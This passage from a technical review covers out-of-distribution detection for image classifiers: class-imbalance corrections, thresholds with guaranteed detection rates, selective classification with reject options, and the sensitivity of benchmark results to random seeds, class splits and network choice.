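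*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors, none of them a one-class model, on a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines this ratio as the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. The familiar images that the detectors wrongly rejected tended to come from rare classes, while the unfamiliar images that they wrongly accepted tended to be labelled as common ones.

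Their explanation is that a detector trained on unbalanced data gives common classes too much room and rare classes too little. To get the probability that a balanced detector would assign to "familiar", one has to multiply the ordinary one by

β(*x*) = Σ γ*ᵧ*(*x*) *P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*y*)

The sum runs over the classes *y*, where *P*(*y* | *x*) is the classifier's probability for the class, *P*(*y*) is the class's share of the training data, and γ*ᵧ*(*x*) is a scaling factor. If γ is constant, an image that the classifier assigns with certainty to a class with a 1% share gets a correction 50 times as large as one it assigns with certainty to a class with a 50% share. Liu and colleagues build this correction into training, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants to leave the classifier unchanged.

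Uneven losses also make the overall false-alarm rate depend on the mix of classes. In the earlier example of a threshold that rejects 9% of cats and 1% of dogs, the overall rate rises from 5% to 7.4% if cats go from half of the images to 80%, even if the cats and dogs look the same as before. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, simulated such changes for a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the false-alarm rate could drift further from 5% as the class shares changed more. They warn that an attacker could flood the system with images from the classes it rejects most often, until its operators stop taking the alarms seriously.

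Their remedy, the separate threshold for each predicted class described earlier, evens out the losses between classes but doesn't protect unusual views. Within each class, stricter rejection still removes the highest-scoring images first, such as a truck seen from above or a white cat in snow.

### A threshold with a guaranteed detection rate

For a safety application, a developer may prefer to fix the detection rate instead of the false-alarm rate, for example by guaranteeing that the system catches 95% of unfamiliar images. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to provide such a guarantee without labeled examples of unfamiliar images. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds with high probability and up to a small error.

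Their method needs a clean set of familiar images, an unlabeled set that mixes familiar and unfamiliar images, and the share α of unfamiliar images in the mixed set. The mixed set could simply be a record of what the system receives in use. For any score *t*, let *F*₀(*t*) be the share of familiar images that score at or below *t*, and let *F*ₘ(*t*) and *Fₐ*(*t*) be the same shares for mixed and unfamiliar images. The mixed set is a blend of the other two groups, so

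*F*ₘ(*t*) = (1 − α) *F*₀(*t*) + α *Fₐ*(*t*)

and therefore

*Fₐ*(*t*) = (*F*ₘ(*t*) − (1 − α) *F*₀(*t*)) / α

*Fₐ*(*t*) is the miss rate at threshold *t*. Suppose α is 10%, and 95% of the clean images and 86% of the mixed ones score at or below *t*. The estimated miss rate is then (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1, or 5%. The algorithm computes this estimate at every observed score and picks the highest threshold whose estimated miss rate is at most the target *q*, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

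Dividing by α magnifies errors. If chance raised the mixed share in the example from 86% to 87%, the estimated miss rate would jump from 5% to 15%. The guarantee therefore requires a lot of data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system catches at least a share 1 − *q* − ε of unfamiliar images if each set contains more than

*n* = ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

images. For δ and ε of 5%, this is about 7,900 images if half of the mixed set is unfamiliar, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 35 million if a hundredth is. Liu and colleagues found that far fewer are enough in practice.

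They tested the method with Isolation Forests of 1,000 trees on artificial data with nine features, shifting the unfamiliar points by 3 standard deviations in three or four of the features. With 10,000 points in each set, the best possible thresholds for catching 90%, 95% and 98% of the unfamiliar points had false-alarm rates of about 0.5%, 1.4% and 3.7%. When a fifth of the mixed set was unfamiliar, the algorithm with a 95% target detected 94.9% of the unfamiliar points, with 1.4% false alarms.

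When only 1% of the points in the mixed set were unfamiliar, the method detected an average of 91.8% of them, with an average false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The median false-alarm rate was only 0.6%, so most thresholds caused few false alarms, but a minority caused a great many. A developer gets just one threshold and couldn't tell from the mixed set alone whether it would cause many false alarms.

On six tables of real data, false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% at a target detection rate of 95%. In the earlier example, these rates would mean rejecting between 356 and 2,663 familiar images to catch about 95 unfamiliar ones. The rates were higher on two image collections, especially MNIST, where the forest didn't separate the new digits well from the familiar ones. The guarantee holds for any detector, but a poor one can meet it only by rejecting much of the familiar data. Under the bell-curve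 assumption, DeepIF would have to reject about 80% of familiar lesions to catch 95% of the new ones.

The developer must also know α or an upper bound on it. If unfamiliar images tend to score higher than familiar ones, the guarantee still holds when the bound is too high, but a bound that is too high also lowers the threshold. When Liu and colleagues overestimated α by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, detection rose by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points.

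Such an overestimate is easy to make. If a person checks 300 mixed images and finds 3 unfamiliar ones, the best estimate of their share is 1%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 2.6%. Estimating α from the scores doesn't solve this problem either. Dietterich, a co-author of the paper, explains in his lecture that the data don't determine α in general. Under reasonable assumptions they give a lower bound, but the guarantee needs an upper bound.

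The threshold stays valid if unfamiliar images later become more or less common, but not if the kinds of unfamiliar images change. If a stream survey sets its threshold using this year's unknown insects, the guarantee does not cover a species that arrives next year. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues exclude attackers, who can choose their images to get past the detector.

### Unfamiliar images and likely errors

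So far, every rejected familiar image has counted as a loss. But rejecting an image is useful if the classifier would have mislabeled it. Selective classification therefore lets a classifier abstain when it is likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) evaluates such a system by its coverage and its accuracy on the inputs it accepts.

In 1970, Chow proposed assigning a penalty to each error and a smaller one to each rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the best rule is then to abstain whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for a rejection, the system should abstain when the probability of an error is above 20%.

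A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted images, against coverage, the share of images accepted, for all thresholds. Suppose a classifier mislabels two of ten familiar images, and those two have the highest and fourth-highest outlier scores. The risk is 20% at full coverage and 11% (one error in nine) after one rejection. It then rises to 14% after three rejections, because the second and third remove correct answers, and falls to zero after the fourth, at 60% coverage. With an ideal score, the two errors would be rejected first and the risk would reach zero at 80% coverage.

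The area under this curve, called AURC, is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. A more accurate classifier has a smaller AURC even if its score ranks errors no better. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) therefore subtracts the AURC that an ideal score would give with the same classifier.

Most wrong answers may come from familiar images. If the classifier is 90% accurate, it mislabels 990 of the 9,900 familiar images in the earlier example, about ten times the number of unfamiliar images. A detector whose false alarms are unrelated to these errors would reject about 50 of the mislabeled images along with 445 correctly labeled ones, and the error rate on accepted familiar images would still be 10%.

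Franc, Prusa and Paplham worked out how the best rule weighs both dangers. It rejects an image when

*r*(*x*) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π/(1 − π) × *g*(*x*) > ε₁

Here *r*(*x*) is the expected cost of the classifier's label if the image is familiar, and *g*(*x*) is the likelihood of such an image among unfamiliar images divided by its likelihood among familiar ones. The constants are the costs of rejecting a familiar image (ε₁), labeling an unfamiliar one (ε₂) and rejecting an unfamiliar one (ε₃). If there are no unfamiliar images, π is zero and the rule becomes Chow's.

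The table applies the rule to three invented images, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong label, ε₁ = 0.2, ε₂ = 2 and ε₃ = 0. The system rejects an image if its total is above 0.2.

| Image | *r* | *g* | Total if 1% are unfamiliar | Total if 10% are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal, either cat or dog | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Truck from an odd angle | 0.02 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Chair with the confident label "truck" | 0.02 | 20 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

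A one-class model would accept the blurred animal, and a test of the classifier's confidence would accept the chair. The decision on the truck depends on the base rate, even though the truck's features and label stay the same.

### Using both scores

In practice, nobody knows *r* and *g* exactly. The highest softmax probability can stand in for *r*, and a one-class score for *g*. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm that uses only familiar data comes close to the best rule for every possible kind of unfamiliar image. They therefore train a second model to tell familiar images from an unlabeled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, and estimate *g* from its output. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of data in 2018, but only to set a threshold on an existing score.

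*Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes work on this joint problem as trying to merge the two scores into one. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) keep the scores separate and give each its own threshold, so the system answers only if an image passes both. They measure coverage on familiar images alone and count every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. The table shows the AURC for the highest softmax probability, the nearest-neighbor distance and both together.

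| Familiar data and type of unfamiliar images | Softmax | Nearest neighbors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar | 20.3% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100, very different | 36.8% | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| ImageNet, similar | 24.1% | 26.1% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet, very different | 9.8% | 10.3% | 7.9% |

Nearest neighbors alone did worse than softmax in three of the four cases, but adding them to softmax always helped, mostly on very different images. Part of this gain is automatic, because the "both" column uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images at each coverage level, so it can't be worse than either score alone.

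Li and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with softmax and ReAct, a score that limits unusually large features before computing the logits. They chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and tested them on MNIST. They measured F1, which is high when most accepted answers are correct and most familiar images get a correct answer. F1 was 26.0 with both scores, 24.4 with softmax alone and 24.9 with ReAct alone. Thresholds chosen on the test images would have given 31.9, so the choice of thresholds mattered more than adding a second score.

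Shin and Kim studied only the detection of the classifier's own errors, and they explain why feature-based detectors tend to do this worse than softmax. Much of the information about errors in the features is how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the softmax already contains. In one comparison, measuring distances within the predicted class instead of across all classes raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 5.6 points when the feature score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax.

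CANARY therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. It then measures the distance to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class in the remaining directions. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into p-values and adds their logarithms, with a weight chosen on ordinary familiar images. The combined score did at least as well as softmax alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and altered test data.

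The gains were small where softmax already ranked errors well. Two vision transformers with the same architecture gained 0.08 and 0.42 points of AUROC, and the one with less reliable softmax confidence gained more. CANARY helped most on collections such as ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, which show known classes in unusual styles or positions. A one-class model might reject many of these images just because they are unusual, including ones the classifier labels correctly.

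## How far can the published results be trusted?

A published miss rate or AUROC depends on which unfamiliar images the detector is tested on and which trained copy of a network supplies the features. Changing either can move the miss rate by tens of percentage points and reverse the ranking of two detectors. Large differences that recur across networks and datasets are fairly reliable, but a small lead in a single table is weak evidence that one detector is better.

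### Two ways to build a test

Researchers take the unfamiliar images either from another collection (a cross-dataset test) or from held-out classes of the same collection (a class-split test). The DeepIF experiment with held-out skin diseases and Mahjabin's experiments with pairs of classes were class-split tests.

Dietterich considers class splits harder, and the difference can be large. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) tested classifiers trained to tell dog breeds apart. Nearest neighbors reached an AUROC of 0.979 when the unfamiliar images showed other objects, but only 0.752 when they showed breeds left out of training.

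Images from a different source aren't always easier to detect, however. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks on some of the classes in CIFAR-100 and applied the softmax test. It detected house numbers better than the held-out classes but tended to do worse on random noise. A method that does well on held-out classes may therefore do worse on stranger images.

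Class splits also involve an arbitrary choice. There are 210 ways to pick six familiar classes from the ten in CIFAR-10, and about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ ways to pick 600 from the 1,000 in ImageNet. Researchers typically average over five splits or fewer. To find out how much the outcome depends on luck, Kirchheim and colleagues ran 1,000 random splits on each of several collections, with five methods that use the classifier's outputs. They repeatedly drew five results per method and noted which method had the best average. Three of the five methods each had a substantial chance of coming first. For some pairs of methods, the difference wasn't statistically significant even over 1,000 splits.

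Their significance test treats the results of two methods as independent. Comparing the methods split by split, on the same networks, should take fewer runs to detect a difference. But Mahjabin used only a few pairs of classes per dataset, so LOF's small lead over the one-class SVM could easily be luck. Isolation Forest came last on all four datasets, which is less likely to be luck.

### When the new class looks more ordinary than the old ones

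An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones. *Testing the Test* examined how often this happens in class splits of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In each dataset, it held out each of the ten classes in turn and fitted nearest neighbors, Isolation Forest and LOF to the other nine, without labels. The inputs were either raw pixels or the codes of a variational autoencoder trained on the nine familiar classes.

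The paper explains the failures by how much the classes overlap, which it measures with "neighborhood leakage". The leakage of an image *i* is the share of its *k* nearest neighbors that belong to another class:

ℓ(*i*) = (number of the *k* nearest neighbors with a different label) / *k*

A dataset's leakage is the average over all its images. It is 0 if every image has only neighbors of its own class. With ten equally large classes, it would be about 0.9 if position had nothing to do with class.

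Suppose *k* is 2 and a single feature has the values 0, 4, 7 and 12 for four dog images and 5 and 6 for two cat images. The dogs at 4 and 7 each have two cats as their nearest neighbors, so their leakage is 1. Each of the other four images has one neighbor from each class and a leakage of 0.5. The average is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.67.

If we now hold out the cats and score each image by its distance to the nearest dog other than itself, the dogs score 4, 3, 3 and 5, and both cats score 1. Every cat looks more ordinary than every dog, so the AUROC is 0. This happens because the cats lie in the middle of the familiar data, while the dogs are spread out and some are far from any other dog.

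The developer would need to know which unfamiliar class will appear before choosing whether to reject high or low scores. Rejecting the lowest scores instead of the highest would raise the AUROC for cats to 1. But if the dogs are held out and the cats are familiar, the same change would lower the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.25, counting ties as half. The reversed score would also accept an image at 1,000 as ordinary.

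The table shows how often this problem occurred, averaged over the three detectors. The last column gives the share of held-out classes with an AUROC above 0.55, using the direction that works for more of those classes.

| Images and features | Leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | Detected with the better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, codes | 0.23 | 23% | 70% |
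| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, codes | 0.79 | 50% | 50% |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 37% |
| Imagenette, codes | 0.84 | 50% | 37% |

On the CIFAR-10 codes, half of the results were below 0.5, which is chance. Only 3% of all the CIFAR-10 results were within 0.05 of chance, so most of these reversals were not small accidents. On Imagenette, a third or more of the results were that close to chance, so some of the reversals there may mean little.

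*Testing the Test* also argues that even a stronger detector might exceed 0.5 on a particular held-out class by exploiting a quirk of that dataset, without learning anything that applies to other new classes. The paper therefore recommends reporting leakage along with the results of a class split.

Leakage is only a rough guide to the problem. It separates Fashion-MNIST from the two collections of photographs, but it doesn't explain the difference within Fashion-MNIST, where the codes have slightly lower leakage than the pixels but far more reversals. Measuring it also requires labels for the held-out class, so developers can use it to check a benchmark but not to predict how a detector will handle an unknown class.

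The experiment didn't include a classifier's features, which may separate classes much better than pixels do. In Mahjabin's tests on such features, LOF performed well above chance on every pair, but each test used only one familiar class, which makes a new class less likely to be mistaken for a familiar one.

### Training the same network again

A random seed determines a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Two runs with different seeds usually reach almost the same accuracy, but their features can represent unfamiliar images very differently.

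Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained ten copies of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The table shows the lowest and highest miss rates among the ten copies, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Nearest neighbors | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 65–78% | 37–71% | 10–45% |
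| iSUN | 49–66% | 31–45% | 5–85% |
| Textures | 62–67% | 39–46% | 22–69% |
| Places365 | 63–66% | 52–54% | 82–93% |

The Mahalanobis distance missed 5% of iSUN images with one trained copy and 85% with another, so a researcher who trained only one copy could have reported either figure. On textures, it beat nearest neighbors with five of the ten seeds and lost with the rest. Some comparisons were stable, and it won on SVHN and lost on Places365 with every seed. The version tested combines several layers, with weights fitted partly on deliberately altered images, which may add to its instability.

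Results on ImageNet varied less, perhaps because its training set is much larger. But across five DenseNets with accuracies between 74.3% and 74.5%, the Mahalanobis distance still missed 44% to 65% of the textures.

Averaging the features of eight ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 reduced the Mahalanobis distance's average miss rate on SVHN from 24.7% to 3.8%, and the standard deviation of that rate from 12.7 to 0.5 points. However, the system then has to run all eight classifiers on every image.

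Results also depend on training length and learning-rate schedule. Szyc's doctoral thesis, *Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2022), compared two 101-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 and 100 epochs (passes through the data), with different learning-rate schedules and accuracies of 94.79% and 94.65%. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.912 on the first network and 0.859 on the second, while softmax had 0.847 and 0.878. The Mahalanobis distance was the best method on the first network but did worse than softmax on the second.

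Szyc also saved a third ResNet every ten epochs and tested each version. At epoch 90, the largest logit was a better score than the Mahalanobis distance on both SVHN and CIFAR-100. At epoch 130 it was worse on both, although the classifier's accuracy had hardly changed. On SVHN, one version of LOF peaked around epoch 40. A researcher could therefore favor a particular detector, deliberately or by accident, by choosing when to stop training.

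### Different networks, different winners

Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023), in *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, compared detectors on six types of network trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the AUROC for SVHN, then for CIFAR-100.

| Network | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance | LOF | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.895, 0.864 | 0.900, 0.874 | 0.872, 0.836 | 0.913, 0.875 |
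| ResNet | 0.923, 0.872 | 0.927, 0.821 | 0.958, 0.826 | 0.964, 0.875 |
| Wide-ResNet | 0.930, 0.868 | 0.979, 0.903 | 0.953, 0.890 | 0.969, 0.909 |
| DenseNet | 0.825, 0.885 | 0.990, 0.911 | 0.977, 0.898 | 0.984, 0.909 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.904, 0.820 | 0.933, 0.872 | 0.899, 0.847 | 0.945, 0.875 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.863, 0.822 | 0.854, 0.870 | 0.760, 0.850 | 0.867, 0.875 |

Walkowiak and colleagues conclude that no detector is best everywhere. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, beats softmax by 0.165 on SVHN with the DenseNet but loses to it by 0.051 on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet. But nearest neighbors come first in nine of the table's twelve comparisons, are never more than 0.010 behind the best of the four methods, and beat LOF every time. The paper's error margins are mostly around 0.001, but they come from splitting the test images in different ways with the same trained networks, so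 they leave out the effect of retraining, which could be much larger.

The paper proposes combining fifteen scores with a small neural network instead of choosing one detector. On CIFAR-100, the network's AUROC was 0.001 to 0.018 higher than nearest neighbors'. But the network had the advantage of training on a fifth of the test images, including unfamiliar ones, and a developer with only familiar data could not train it this way.

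### What shared benchmarks control

If every paper chooses its own datasets and settings, its results are hard to compare with others. The OpenOOD project therefore provides common test data, trained networks and code. *OpenOOD* (2022) divides the unfamiliar collections into "near" ones, which differ from the familiar data only in the classes they show, and "far" ones, which also differ visibly in style or source. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tightened the rules in several ways:

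- They removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped in content with the CIFAR classes.
- They excluded the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet sets because of their resizing artifacts.
- They set aside separate familiar and unfamiliar images for tuning, and the unfamiliar ones show none of the classes used in the test.
- They trained each network three times, except on the full ImageNet, where the first version of the benchmark had used a single run.

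For CIFAR-10, the near collections are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Zhang and colleagues prefer using these to splitting CIFAR-10, which would leave only a few classes on each side. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were both selected from the same larger collection, so they differ little apart from their classes.

The next table gives some of the AUROCs, first for near images and then for far ones. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet classes. The relative Mahalanobis distance is an image's distance to the closest class minus its distance to the training data as a whole. ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data. ASH removes many of the activations in a late layer before computing the logits.

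| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.880, 0.907 | 0.833, 0.901 | 0.760, 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842, 0.897 | 0.619, 0.747 | 0.554, 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898, 0.922 | 0.826, 0.881 | 0.770, 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.906, 0.930 | 0.816, 0.932 | 0.711, 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887, 0.935 | 0.787, 0.913 | 0.721, 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753, 0.785 | 0.824, 0.939 | 0.782, 0.957 |

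Nearest neighbors do well on CIFAR-10, as in the comparison by Walkowiak and colleagues, but they do worse than softmax, the simplest method, on near images in both ImageNet tests. In the table, ASH has the best results on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. A detector's success on small images is therefore weak evidence that it will work on large ones with many more classes.

The labels "near" and "far" can also mislead. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the collections by how hard they were for detectors, so the lower AUROCs for near images follow partly from that choice and don't establish that similarity makes images hard to detect. For CIFAR-10, the grouping depends on what the images show, but Szyc points out that a network's features may not match a person's idea of similarity. Szyc used one network to pick the easiest and hardest images, then tested them on another. The Mahalanobis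 distance had an AUROC of 0.845 on the hard images from SVHN, a "far" collection, and above 0.999 on the easy images from CIFAR-100, a "near" one.

According to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's page from June 2026, version 1.5 is the latest release, though its developers have since added more detectors. Neither these additions nor the main version 1.5 results include an Isolation Forest, LOF or an ordinary one-class SVM fitted to a classifier's features. The evidence on these models comes from smaller studies with fewer controls.

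The project releases its trained networks, so a developer could fit an Isolation Forest to their features and run the missing test. The forest makes random cuts, so its results would vary with the random seed as well as with the network. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) handles this problem for another detector by starting it from five random seeds on each of the benchmark's three CIFAR-10 networks. Doing the same with a forest would show whether a difference in AUROC comes from the cuts or from the network.

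## Can a classifier's features show that an object is new?

A classifier's features can show that an object is new if the object activates an unusual combination of them or too few of the familiar ones, but nothing in the classifier's training ensures that it will do either. Training on more classes or on sample outliers helps if these have something in common with the new objects. Features from very large pretrained networks are excellent for detecting images from a completely different field, but much less reliable for detecting a new class of the same kind as the known ones.

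### What the classifier never had to learn

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that better scoring rules can't solve the problem. A network that separates cats from dogs has no reason to represent what sets both apart from anything else, such as an airplane. A one-class model measures whether an image's features lie far from those of the training images, and softmax measures whether the label is uncertain, but neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution.

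To illustrate this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks confidently labeled dogs as trucks.

Networks with two or three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each unfamiliar collection, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using features from the last hidden layer. A real detector has no unfamiliar images to train on, so they call this classifier an oracle. They treat its remaining error (one minus its AUROC) as irreducible. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the harder collections from the familiar images.

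The experiment shows that some of the error comes from the features and not from the choice of one-class model. Calling that error "irreducible" is too strong, because a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't. An earlier layer may also retain information that the last one has lost, as with the pacemakers in chest X-rays.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove an idealized version of the argument. They describe training as minimizing

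*I*(*x*; *z*) − β *I*(*z*; *y*)

Here *x* is the image, *z* its features and *y* its label. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and the constant β sets the weight given to predicting the label. The best features predict the label and contain as little else as possible. If every training image is an X-ray, the properties that mark it as an X-ray don't help with the diagnosis, so ideal features leave them out.

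In practice, training discards less information. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 50-layer ResNet on each of ten narrow collections, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides, and tested it on images from other fields. At a 5% false-alarm rate, softmax missed 38.9% of these images on average, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 16.2%. The features evidently held much information that softmax didn't use.

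### Differences that a one-class model can't find

A one-class model may fail even when the features do separate new objects from known ones. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, explains this for familiar and unfamiliar features that follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ. If Δ is the difference between their means, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends only on the length

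*D* = ‖Σ^(−1/2) Δ‖

and not on the direction of Δ. A model fitted to familiar data has never seen the unfamiliar mean, so it can't give extra weight to the direction that matters.

If new objects in the earlier example of 512 independent features with variance 1 were shifted by 4 along only one direction, a linear classifier that uses only this direction would have an AUROC of 0.998. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the variation in all 512 directions, which dilutes the shift, so its AUROC would be only about 0.64. Removing 480 of the irrelevant directions would raise it to about 0.88.

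In a similar experiment on their ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to help choose between 32 and 256 directions, then computed the Mahalanobis distance from these alone. The AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar collection made others harder to detect, so a developer can't choose them in advance.

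Balachandran tested photographs, text and scanned documents. On most sets of similar classes, a linear classifier trained with unfamiliar examples beat the best unsupervised detector by only 0.02 to 0.10. The one-class SVM, Isolation Forest and LOF also scored below the linear classifier. The gap was wider in a harder case, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The linear classifier reached 0.953 there, while the better of nearest neighbors and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.635.

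### Unusual is not the same as unfamiliar

A perfect description of the familiar images wouldn't settle the matter either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is unfamiliar are

π/(1 − π) × *p*(*x* | unfamiliar) / *p*(*x* | familiar)

where π is again the share of unfamiliar images. The ratio on the right is the *g*(*x*) in the rejection rule of Franc and colleagues. A one-class model can estimate at most its denominator.

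Li and colleagues give an example with a single feature. Its familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and its unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each value by its distance from 0, the center of the familiar data, gives an AUROC of 0.855. Measuring from a distant point such as −100 describes the familiar data very poorly but raises the AUROC to 0.921. If the unfamiliar values were centered on −2 instead, measuring from −100 would lower the AUROC to 0.079.

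They found the same conflict in the features of a ResNet trained on ImageNet. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix of the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did, the model's fit to the familiar images grew steadily worse, but its detection of new classes steadily improved.

A description can also be too detailed. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the training data, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to 10. A model that tracks each breed's frequency will assign a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat, but this difference doesn't help it detect that an airplane is new.

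Combining a feature score with softmax doesn't remove these problems. Li and colleagues added the normalized Mahalanobis distance to the softmax score, which helped some networks detect close-ups of textures. It gave no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, or on ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet images that show none of the usual 1,000 classes. When a new object has the same features as a known one, its logits are also the same, so both scores fail to detect it.

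### Detecting what is missing

Tests based on a classifier can detect that an object is new even if the classifier doesn't represent what is new about it. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that these tests detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier has neither the fur nor the ears that would produce a high logit. In the earlier example, the cat's largest logit was 4 and the airplane's was −2, although softmax gave both images the same confidence.

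Dietterich and Guyer found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-100, images of new classes had fewer features above a given activation level than images of known classes. They then compared four scores on held-out classes. The table gives the AUROCs for three. The fourth, DICE, computes the logits from only a tenth of the weights, and its AUROC was within 0.05 of that of the largest logit on every dataset.

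| Familiar data | Largest logit | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 classes | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| Imagenette, 6 classes | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier new classes | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder new classes | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The hypothesis predicts this order because a logit counts only the features that matter for its class, while the Mahalanobis distance uses one set of weights for all classes. On Imagenette, the Mahalanobis distance scored new classes as slightly more ordinary than known ones. But the comparison left out nearest neighbors, which beat softmax on similar images in the OpenOOD tests with CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis distance has also done far better on other networks, so the table is weak evidence against distance-based scores in general.

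The hypothesis may also explain why Isolation Forest struggles with a classifier's features. In the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, Dietterich and Guyer set a threshold that 40% of all activations exceeded. No feature exceeded it on more than 65% of familiar images, so a low value on any one feature is common even for familiar images. A new object differs in having many low features at once, and Isolation Forest is poorly suited to finding this pattern because it cuts along single features. In his lecture, Dietterich shows a map of a CIFAR-10 network's features in which many images of new classes lie near the center, between the known classes, while others overlap with the known classes.

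Isolation Forest does better on features that people have chosen. The same lecture describes a comparison of eight methods on 11,888 datasets derived from 19 ordinary tables. Nearest neighbors and Isolation Forest performed best, and the one-class SVM and SVDD performed worst.

### Hidden cats and unknown machines

A detector that rejects images because familiar features are missing will make predictable mistakes. Suppose the cat logit is twice the sum of the activations of a fur feature and a whisker feature, and the system rejects an image if that logit is below 5.

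| Image | Fur | Whiskers | Logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 2 | 10 | Correctly accepted |
| Airplane | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Correctly rejected |
| Cat mostly hidden by a box | 1 | 0 | 2 | Wrongly rejected |
| Fox | 3 | 1 | 8 | Wrongly accepted |
| Cat beside an unknown machine | 3 | 2 | 10 | Machine overlooked |

Dietterich and Guyer blurred known objects in photographs, which they regard as an extreme form of hiding them. The AUROC for telling known objects from new ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to confuse new categories with very similar known ones, with high confidence.

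For scenes with several objects, Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding each object and scoring it separately. They also propose a detector for anything that looks like an object. If the detector finds a region that activates few of the classifier's features, that region may contain a new object.

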